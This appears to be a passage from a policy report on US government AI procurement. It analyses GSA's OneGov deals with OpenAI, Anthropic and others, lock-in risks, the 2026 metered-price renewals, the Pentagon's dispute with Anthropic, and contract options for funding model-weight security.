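Anthropic can charge more at renewal if employees become attached to Claude in particular. If they become attached to having a good chatbot, the agency will have to buy one, but it can still make suppliers compete. Several of the largest customers had more than one product, so their staff could compare them. Tillipman's habit argument is probably strongest for people with months of saved work in one tool, and weaker for those who ask an occasional question.

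Taking AI away would be harder than changing supplier. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters survey in which 27 per cent of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. If an agency let its subscriptions lapse, some of its staff might carry on with personal accounts.

### The replies from GSA and Emily Murphy

GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. In its published answers to agencies' questions, it says agencies can still choose the products that suit them and must follow the usual ordering rules, including getting quotes and documenting that other sellers had a fair chance. It also says OneGov agreements result from competitive processes. That is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI and Anthropic offers, which GSA introduced by changing Carahsoft's existing contract.

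Lawrence Hale, a senior official in GSA's technology purchasing office, told FedScoop that GSA had deliberately kept the early deals short so agencies could try the products at low risk. He said GSA would look at demand, performance and the market before deciding what came next. A short trial limits the damage from a bad choice, but it does less to prevent habit, since a year is long enough for people to get used to a tool.

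Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued that the government loses leverage when each agency buys separately. She has a good point, because a supplier will offer more to keep the whole government as a customer than to keep one department. Tillipman's argument is about the ability to leave. The two don't really contradict each other, because a very large customer that can't leave may still get a poor price.

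Greg Barbaccia never expected the one-dollar price to last, but he expected suppliers to provide usage and cost figures, which he thought would at least make the next price transparent.

Emily Murphy's test of a good deal is whether you get something you need for less than you were willing to pay. The test works well for a first purchase but can be misleading at renewal, because lock-in raises the amount an agency is willing to pay. In the two-year example, the agency would pay its current supplier up to $190 for something a new customer could get for $100. A renewal at $180 would pass Murphy's test, even though the agency would be paying $80 more than a new customer because of its earlier choice.

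### How quickly the government dropped Anthropic

Anthropic's experience in 2026 was almost the opposite of lock-in. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology at once. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the designation, according to Tillipman.

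Anthropic probably lost little revenue directly. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2 per cent of its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the one-dollar offer had brought in almost nothing. The full loss may be larger, because the designation also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Defense Department.

Some civilian agencies acted on the president's order. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, began moving its internal chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Gemini. But if the order removed Claude from GSA's list of agreements, Claude was back within ten weeks. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), dated 7 May, listed Claude at $1 until 10 August. By September relations had improved outside the Pentagon. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the commerce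 secretary, Howard Lutnick, had described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", while the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the designation still stood.

The courts have split. In *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, Kelley (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found in August that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon had also acted under a second law, and Anthropic challenged that action separately in Washington. An appeals court there ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13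 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that its past decisions made a rehearing likely.

Civilian use of Claude grew quickly despite the dispute. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reported that use across federal civilian agencies had risen about 20-fold in the year to October. It also reported that the number of weekly Claude for Government users had risen about eightfold since February, and that around 500 federal, state and local organisations were using Claude. Anthropic did not give the starting numbers, and the 20-fold increase is measured from before HHS gave Claude to its whole workforce. Until users on the dollar offer became paying customers, their growing use only added to Anthropic's costs.

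The Pentagon found it harder to stop using Claude than the president's order implied. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic withdrew it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The military was reportedly using Claude in operations in Iran while the Pentagon was blacklisting Anthropic. Anthropic still lost the customer despite this dependence. A developer would struggle to borrow money for an expensive secure data centre against revenue that one political dispute could end.

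### The renewals, in order

OpenAI was the first to replace its dollar price. On 10 September 2026 GSA announced that agencies would get 50 per cent off ChatGPT's metered price, which is based on the number of tokens used, the pieces of text a model processes and produces. The agreement runs for 27 months from 1 October 2026, with no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. The discount also covers FedRAMP-authorised versions and is open to state, local and tribal governments. Stanton said agencies had wanted to try the technology before going through a long purchasing process, and called payment by use "the next logical step".

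Anthropic first extended its dollar offer, with GSA moving the end date from 10 August to 30 September and then to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October Anthropic announced a 40 per cent discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and its API, again without a minimum spend. The discount applies when agencies buy directly from Anthropic, which said it would add purchases through cloud providers in the following months. Anthropic also planned a programme to help agencies use Claude.

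Google kept its price at 47 cents. Will (2026) reports in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* that Google extended the offer in September to 15 November, then let it lapse for two days before GSA's website showed a new end date of 28 February 2027. Google declined to comment. The agreement also gives agencies 20 per cent off Google's own cloud services, so agencies attracted by the low price of Gemini may still bring Google revenue.

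| Product | Price in 2025 | Price in late November 2026 | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 per agency | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

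Agencies had little time to react. GSA published OpenAI's new terms 20 days before the dollar price ended, and Anthropic published its terms four days before. An agency that disliked the new price could hardly have run a competition and moved its staff to another product in that time. Agencies that had planned for per-user prices, as Carahsoft had suggested, also had to redo their budgets for metered prices.

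### What the new terms protect

The renewals give agencies more price protection than the 2025 offers did. An agency that starts using ChatGPT knows its discount until the end of 2028. This is closer to the price commitment that the buying-in rule recommends, though it came after the agencies had adopted the products.

GSA promised "stable, discounted pricing", but its announcement fixes only the percentage discount. Suppose the list price is $10 per million tokens and an agency pays $5. If OpenAI raised the list price to $14, the agency would pay $7, or 40 per cent more, with the same discount. The bill also depends on how many tokens a task takes. A newer model that reasons at length before answering might use three times as many, tripling the cost even at the same price per token. But if competition lowers list prices, the agency will pay less per token.

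FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reported that Gartner, a research firm, had warned that metered costs are hard to predict because suppliers don't explain clearly how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, pointed out that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. If 950 people in an agency each use $10 of tokens a year and 50 people who run AI agents each use $1,000, the total is $59,500, and 5 per cent of the staff account for 84 per cent of it. GSA advises agencies to set limits and review their usage reports regularly.

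Because there is no minimum spend, an agency can cut its use or leave at any time without a penalty. This helps offset the tendency to stay with a familiar product, but it also means neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can count on a particular amount of revenue.

GSA has also started charging for USAi, which agencies used to get free. By late November GSA listed the price as a platform fee plus the cost of whatever the agency uses, which GSA passes on. Agencies could use the platform to try models from different suppliers, so the charge makes it a little more expensive for them to avoid depending on one. The platform fee goes to GSA and adds nothing to the developers' budgets.

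### HHS and the contract only Anthropic could win

The clearest case of dependence so far is HHS, which gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 19 October 2026, twelve days before the dollar offer ended, the department announced that it planned to buy continued Claude services from Anthropic without open competition.

HHS argued that only Claude could meet its needs. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), those needs included chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis, along with access to applications and administrative controls. Other chatbots do most of these things, and HHS had already given all its staff ChatGPT. The department could still justify its claim because it defined the requirement as continuity of its existing Claude deployment, which only Anthropic could provide.

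Tillipman told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. If moving to another supplier was too expensive or too much trouble, she said, HHS had negotiated badly despite all the warnings. She accused the department of skipping a competition to avoid a nuisance and said "that's not a normal justification." The Defense Department's IT agency had given a similar reason for placing a Microsoft order without competition in 2024.

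HHS described the award as a limited, interim measure. It plans to hold a competition for a standing agreement under which it can order AI services from several companies. HHS may have run out of time because the dollar offer was ending and the competition wasn't ready. That would be a milder kind of lock-in, though the existing supplier would still keep the business for now. A bridge contract of a few months would do little harm to competition, but if HHS keeps renewing it, Tillipman's reading will look right.

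The FDA, though part of the same department, had meanwhile started replacing Claude in Elsa. Its staff type their questions into Elsa, so the agency can change the underlying model without asking them to learn a new product. Employees who use Claude directly have projects and habits tied to it. An agency that puts its own interface between its staff and the model can therefore probably switch suppliers more easily, but it has to pay to build and maintain that interface.

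### When a discounted sale makes money

Metered prices bring in real revenue, so a sale to an agency can now leave money after incremental costs, called a contribution. Whether it does depends on the discount and the developer's gross margin, the share of the price left after paying to serve the customer.

Take usage with a list price of $1. If the gross margin at list price is *g*, serving the customer costs 1 − *g*. With a discount of *d*, the customer pays 1 − *d*. The contribution is the difference:

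(1 − *d*) − (1 − *g*) = *g* − *d*

To express this as a share of what the customer actually pays, divide by the discounted price:

contribution ÷ price paid = (*g* − *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The sale adds to profit only if the gross margin at list price is larger than the discount. OpenAI therefore needs a margin above 50 per cent, and Anthropic one above 40 per cent.

If the margin before discounts is 60 per cent, OpenAI would keep (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 20 cents of every dollar an agency pays, and Anthropic would keep 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or about 33 cents. If the margin is 45 per cent, Anthropic would keep about 8 cents, but OpenAI would lose 10 cents on every dollar it received, so its losses would grow with use.

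The best available guide to actual margins is the ratio in Anthropic's prospectus of 48 cents in computing costs to each dollar of revenue, which suggests a margin of about 52 per cent. OpenAI's total spending for 2025 is not a useful guide to margins because it includes the cost of developing new models.

| Gross margin at list price | Contribution with OpenAI's 50% discount | Contribution with Anthropic's 40% discount |
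|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% of price paid | 33% of price paid |
| 52% | 4% of price paid | 20% of price paid |
| 45% | −10% of price paid | 8% of price paid |

The 52 per cent margin could be too low or too high. If the 48 cents include computing for training, serving customers costs less than 48 cents. Many of Anthropic's customers may also pay less than list price, in which case the margin at list price is higher. But the figure leaves out support staff and any reseller's commission. A commission of 5 per cent of the price would reduce Anthropic's contribution from 20 to 15 per cent and turn a 4 per cent contribution for OpenAI into a small loss. So Anthropic probably makes some money on its discounted sales, while OpenAI may be close to breaking even.

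In the agency described earlier, 400 of 1,000 employees use ChatGPT, and each user costs OpenAI $20 a year in computing. With a 60 per cent margin, each user's annual usage would cost $50 at list price and $25 after the discount, so the agency would pay $10,000 a year instead of $1. That is only slightly more than the $9,550 it would have spent on 50 licences at the old price, and it would cover all 400 users. OpenAI would keep $2,000 after computing costs, having lost almost $8,000 during the promotional year.

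### What Anthropic's savings estimate implies

Anthropic estimates that its new agreement will save the government $1 billion. If the entire saving comes from the 40 per cent discount, governments would pay $1.5 billion for products with a list price of $2.5 billion ($1 billion ÷ 0.40).

Anthropic's contribution would then be (*g* − *d*) multiplied by $2.5 billion. That would be $125 million at a margin of 45 per cent, $300 million at 52 per cent and $500 million at 60 per cent. If the estimate covers the whole agreement, which lasts roughly 27 months, the middle figure is about $133 million a year. The annual costs of FedRAMP and similar rules would reduce this only slightly.

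The estimate assumes heavy use. Spread over 27 months, $1.5 billion is about $670 million a year. If it all came from the roughly two million civilian employees of the executive branch, it would average more than $330 each, well above the old $191 price of a ChatGPT licence. At a 52 per cent margin, Anthropic would spend about $530 million a year on computing for governments, almost four times the high estimate of computing costs for all five companies during the promotional year. State and local customers could account for some of the difference, as could agents, which use many more tokens than chats. But no government has promised to buy anything, and a company announcing a discount has an obvious reason to estimate generously.

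If the forecast comes true, the promotional year was a good investment. A contribution of $300 million over 27 months is about $11 million a month. At that rate, Anthropic would recover $208 million, the high estimate of the whole industry's promotional losses, in about 19 months, and its own share much sooner.

The money could also help a security team. But even the full $300 million is 1.5 per cent of $20 billion, the low end of Nevo's estimate for SL5 data centres, and the announced terms don't restrict how Anthropic spends it. When they announced the renewals, GSA and the companies again described security as protecting government data and systems, and did not mention guarding model weights.

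### How far the lock-in prediction came true

The end of the dollar price doesn't by itself confirm Tillipman's prediction, because GSA officials had also expected the price to end. A supplier exploits lock-in when it charges existing customers more than it could charge a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic have not visibly done this, since state and local governments, which never had the dollar offers, get the same discounts as the federal agencies that did.

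Competition probably helped keep the new prices down. When OpenAI and Anthropic set them, agencies could still get Gemini, Grok or Perplexity for less than a dollar. In the two-year example, a rival's free year lowered the maximum a supplier could charge from $190 to $90. OpenAI's half-price tokens are consistent with competitive pressure, but also with OpenAI wanting its customers to use as much as possible.

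Tillipman's account of how agencies become dependent has held up better than her forecast that they would lose their leverage. HHS said it needed to continue with the product it already had, and the Pentagon had trouble giving up Claude even when it wanted to. Yet GSA got large discounts lasting more than two years, with no minimum spend. It might have got better terms if it had settled the later prices in August 2025, before anyone depended on the products.

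Under metered prices, suppliers could also earn more without raising the price, because the bill grows as employees hand more of their work to AI, and a manager may find it difficult to cut back. The first full year of these bills will be better evidence of lock-in than the announcements were, especially if GSA publishes how many agencies stayed with each supplier. Unless the companies extend their offers again, Google's ends in February 2027 and xAI's and Perplexity's end in March. After that, an agency unhappy with its bill will have no nearly free alternative.

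## Contract terms that could pay for security

In the OneGov deals, agencies pay fixed prices for commercial products, such as 47 cents for Gemini or half price for a million ChatGPT tokens. An agency's bill stays the same whether the developer later doubles its security budget or cuts it in half.

Under a fixed-price contract, officials don't have to examine the developer's accounts, and a developer that finds a cheaper way to run its models keeps the savings. But an agency that wants to pay for protecting model weights needs a different kind of contract, or an extra term in the fixed-price one.

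### Charging the government a share of the cost

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays what the work costs, up to an agreed limit, and usually adds a fee as profit. Agencies use these contracts when nobody can predict the cost well enough to set a price, as with a new fighter aircraft.

Federal cost principles determine what the contractor can charge. Each cost must be reasonable in amount and benefit the contract at least in part. The government pays the whole salary of an engineer who works only on its contract. Guards, staff vetting and network monitoring protect the whole company, so the contractor spreads their cost across all its work and charges the government a share.

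Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on company-wide security, and government contracts make up 5 per cent of its cost base, the total over which it spreads such expenses. It can charge the government:

$100 million × 5% = $5 million

Under this method, the government pays part of the developer's security costs, but the payment may not add any security. If the developer would have spent the $100 million anyway, the government's $5 million only reimburses part of that spending. If the developer raises its security budget by $20 million, it can charge the government only $1 million more and must cover the other $19 million itself. A defence manufacturer that does 80 per cent of its work for the government could charge it $16 million of the same increase, so the manufacturer has a much stronger reason to spend.

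Frontier developers are far below an 80 per cent share, or even 5 per cent. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. If revenue is a rough guide to its cost base, a 5 per cent share would require about $2.3 billion a year of cost-reimbursed government work. Its Pentagon agreement, at the full $100 million a year, would have made up about 0.2 per cent of the cost base and let it charge the government roughly $200,000 of a $100 million security budget.

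Purchasing rules also generally bar cost-reimbursement contracts for commercial products, and agencies buy ChatGPT and Claude as commercial products. The government could use such a contract for custom work, such as a model built for an intelligence agency. The developer would then need an accounting system that satisfies federal auditors, who might also object that guarding an unreleased model does nothing for the contract.

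### Four other ways to pay

| Instrument | Does it pay for security? | Does it bind the money to weights? | Would developers accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately priced security item | Yes, an agreed sum | Yes, if payment depends on an outside test | Probably, if the price covers the cost |
| Minimum purchase commitment | Only through profit on the sales | Only if the commitment depends on a security level | Readily, if it has no conditions |
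| Research agreement outside the usual rules | Yes, if security is the work | Yes, through milestones | Probably, since several have signed such agreements for other work |
| Direct grant | Yes, for approved costs | Yes, though it may replace the developer's own money | Depends on the audits and conditions |

An agency could add a separately priced security item to an ordinary contract. Suppose it buys $80 million of model use and offers another $20 million if an independent assessor confirms that every system holding the model's weights meets SL4, RAND's level for resisting the routine operations of the most capable states. If the work costs $15 million, the developer makes $5 million. If it costs $30 million, the developer will probably decline, and the agency will have learned that $20 million is too little. Because the agency pays for a result, it doesn't need to track how the developer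 spends the money. But it has to choose a security level the developer hasn't reached and wasn't about to reach anyway.

The main difficulty is testing whether a company has met the required security level. RAND's levels describe attackers, so assessors would need a more detailed standard before the government could fairly withhold $20 million from a company that failed. The government would also need the right to inspect systems unrelated to its own data. Tillipman (2026), in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, argues that the government has failed to secure adequate audit rights when it buys AI through commercial routes.

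Budgets are also a problem, because Congress provides money for particular purposes. A health department would struggle to justify spending its software budget on protecting Anthropic's unreleased models from Chinese hackers. The Defense Department could justify that more easily.

A minimum purchase commitment would guarantee a developer revenue, which the 2026 renewals don't. But the developer can spend only the contribution, the money left after the cost of serving the customer. If that is 20 per cent of the price, as in the estimate for Anthropic's discounted sales, $1 billion of guaranteed purchases yields $200 million. To cover a $20 billion data centre programme this way, the government would have to guarantee $100 billion of purchases.

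Such a guarantee is also hard for agencies to give, because they generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't yet provided. A multi-year promise therefore needs special authority or a fee that the government pays if it cancels. A lender would probably insist on the fee, because in February 2026 the president ordered agencies to drop Anthropic.

Some agencies can fund research through an "other transaction" agreement, which lies outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Tillipman explains that the two sides negotiate their own terms, including how to settle disputes. The government could use such an agreement to pay a developer to build and test a device that limits how fast data leaves the machines holding the model weights, with a payment at each milestone. These agreements suit new technology better than continuing expenses such as guards and monitoring. The work would be most useful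 if other developers could adopt the results.

The government can fund security through a grant without buying anything, and can restrict the grant to approved costs. The developer could still move its own money elsewhere. A matching grant reduces this problem by funding only increases in security spending. If the developer spent $50 million on protecting model weights last year and the government pays half of anything above that, a budget of $90 million this year earns a grant of $20 million. Some of the increase might have happened without the grant, since these companies are growing fast. Congress might also balk at giving public money to a company with as much cash as Anthropic.

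### What the Pentagon agreed to pay for

The Pentagon was prepared to pay the same developers more than a dollar. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop AI agents for military and office work. OpenAI had signed its agreement the month before.

A ceiling is the most the government may spend. The four awards would come to $800 million only if the Pentagon used all its options to buy more, which Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted "isn't guaranteed". The Pentagon initially obligated, or legally committed to pay, $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1 per cent of the company's $200 million ceiling. HigherGov's commercial copy of federal procurement data lists the same amount for Anthropic (*Other Transaction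 Agreement HQ08832590014*) and Google (*Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*).

The Pentagon's award to OpenAI turned out to be less different from other big technology contracts than it first looked. At the time of the award, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted its one-year schedule with contracts that have huge advertised values, run for many years and guarantee only a small part of the money. But by 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and added one dollar, for a total of $1,999,999 (HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*).

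The Pentagon has probably spent more on these companies than those figures show. The entries for Anthropic and Google date from August 2025, before the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Gemini. Some money also goes through other agreements. US Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. That is more than OpenAI's better-known agreement had brought it by the following March.

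The Pentagon did not describe any of the $200 million awards as payment for the developers' own security. CDAO's announcement doesn't mention such payment, and the award notices for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe the work as prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". These three agreements pay a fixed amount and are exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, so they don't work like the 5 per cent example. If a developer kept a fifth of a $2 million payment after costs, it would have $400,000 to spend as it liked, enough for one or two security engineers.

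A security payment could still be hidden in the contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted, that the investigative news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They show AI companies and the Pentagon working closely and sharing information with each other. OpenAI later agreed to place its engineers inside military units.

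One task that comes fairly close to security was to help the Pentagon foresee the dangers of the companies' next models through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to an extract in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubted the contracts' claim that the companies are good at this. The forecasting, however good, gives the Pentagon advice about models but doesn't protect their weights from theft.

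Google's part of the deal may do a little more to protect model weights. It included computing environments cut off from outside networks, according to Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*. A copy of Gemini in one of these environments would be much harder to steal, but a thief could still target a copy elsewhere.

Other transaction agreements leave the terms to negotiation, so the Pentagon could legally have made part of each $200 million depend on reaching SL4. But it wanted prototypes quickly, and a security milestone might have delayed them.

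### Requirements that come without money

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to create a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its contract rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme that checks contractors' security. The rules would cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

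A Pentagon security rule for companies that develop and store AI could do more to protect model weights than FedRAMP does. FedRAMP reviews the service that an agency uses, but the rule could extend to the internal systems where companies train models and keep copies of the weights. Its effect depends largely on how the Pentagon defines AI developed "for" the department. If the definition covers only the customised military version of a model, a developer could leave the security of its ordinary models unchanged.

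An authorisation act sets policy but doesn't provide money. A developer with a fixed-price contract would have to recover the cost of compliance through its price, while one with a cost-reimbursement contract could charge the government a share. Congress requires the Pentagon to weigh costs against benefits when it sets the requirements, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a summary in a database of AI legislation.

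The Pentagon does not appear to have published the framework yet, and its other deadlines under the act suggest that firm rules are still some way off. Section 1533 gives it until June 2027 to finish a separate framework for assessing AI models, which must include security requirements (WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025)). Section 1512 required a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI by 31 August 2026. Three weeks before that date, the Pentagon still had to report the findings to Congress, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The review must recommend any additional resources the department needs, so the Pentagon could use it to tell Congress if it thinks it should help pay for developers' security.

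The White House has asked for voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). An auditor might well check who can copy the model weights, but a company could have sound internal controls overall and still fall well short of SL4.

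The administration was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If a binding version covered the security of model weights, purchasing officials would have a test to write into contracts, but developers would still pay for the security work themselves.

### Asking for security instead of a discount

The developers spent somewhere between $15 million and $208 million serving agencies for almost nothing. The government could instead have paid an ordinary price and asked each company to spend more on protecting its weights, so the one-dollar price does not by itself show that procurement can't improve security.

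For the agency with 1,000 employees, for example, the dollar offer leaves OpenAI $16,549 a year worse off than selling 50 licences at the old price. If the agency bought the licences instead, OpenAI could spend the difference on weight security and be as well off as under the dollar offer. If all 3.5 million people with access worked in agencies like this one, the same arrangement would provide about $58 million a year for security, and agencies would pay about $33 million in licence fees.

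But OpenAI would give up much of what it hoped to gain from the offer. At a dollar, 400 employees learn to use ChatGPT, while at $191 each, only 50 do. If each user brings in $5 a year after computing costs once metered prices begin, the first group is worth $2,000 a year to OpenAI and the second only $250. A discount helps create the later demand that pays for it, but a security requirement doesn't, so a developer would probably concede less on security than on price for the same agency's business.

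A discount also costs the developer much less than its value at list price. OpenAI could offer that agency $191,000 worth of licences at list price for about $8,000 in computing. But a developer that promises to spend $191,000 on engineers for weight security has to pay the full amount. GSA's estimate of $1.4 billion in AI savings is therefore much higher than the amount of security spending it could have obtained instead.

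In some cases, though, security could be easier to ask for than a discount. Suppose a protective measure costs a developer $10 million and would save it $9 million in expected losses from theft. The developer won't buy the measure on its own, but would with another $1 million of benefit. If the government asked for the measure instead of a $1 million discount, it would get $10 million of new security. If the measure saved the developer $11 million, the developer should have been planning to buy it already, and the government would be giving up a discount for nothing. If it saved only $2 million, the government would have to offer $8 million. The government therefore does best by requesting measures that the developer is close to buying anyway, and officials would need to know a good deal about the developer's plans to find them.

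A larger discount leaves a vendor somewhat less willing to accept security requirements, but giving up a dollar of discount does not necessarily get the government a dollar of security. At the 40 per cent discount on metered use, Anthropic's estimate of $1 billion in savings implies $2.5 billion of use at list price. If GSA had accepted 30 per cent instead, agencies would pay another $250 million over the agreement, or about $111 million a year. GSA could have required Anthropic to spend that money on weight security beyond its existing plans. Agencies would in effect be paying for security as a separately priced item, and raising that much would depend on their using Claude as heavily as Anthropic expects.

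GSA has little reason to propose a smaller discount in return for better security. It judges OneGov largely by how much agencies save, so a smaller discount would make the programme look worse even if the added security prevented a theft. Agencies would also pay more for a benefit that goes mostly to the public.

### Whether demands would drive sellers away

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer will refuse some demands even from a large customer. Anthropic put an agreement worth up to $200 million at risk by rejecting "any lawful use" terms. But it objected to how the military might use Claude, and a demand for better security for model weights does not raise that objection. Anthropic had itself asked the government for stronger security protocols in 2025.

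Sellers can also bargain. The Pentagon wanted OpenAI to supply models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said it rejected the wording and the department removed it. What happened is unclear, because a government lawyer first confirmed that the document containing those words was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. If OpenAI's account is right, a developer can refuse a term and still keep the customer, so a security requirement might also end up weaker than the government first proposed.

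The government can choose among suppliers, which limits how much any one of them can resist. In May 2026 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic, agreed to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks for what the department called "lawful operational use" (DW). Tillipman recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff he assumed xAI would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". In August technology firms were offering the White House ideas in order to keep their federal contracts (Tucker 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

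These examples don't show that the companies would accept an expensive demand. Federal sales are a small part of their business, and even the full $200 million was 2 per cent of the annual revenue OpenAI claimed in June 2025. On Anthropic's optimistic forecast, its discounted government sales might contribute about $133 million a year. The business would still be worth having if a security requirement cost $50 million a year, but at $500 million Anthropic would lose $367 million a year by staying and would need some other reason to agree.

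Slower research could be the larger cost. Anthropic was spending about $62 million a day on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $23 billion a year. A rule that wasted 1 per cent of that computing would cost it about $226 million a year, more than the whole forecast contribution from government sales. More developers are therefore likely to keep selling to the government if the rule names the attacker they must stop and lets them choose the method than if it tells them how to run their laboratories.
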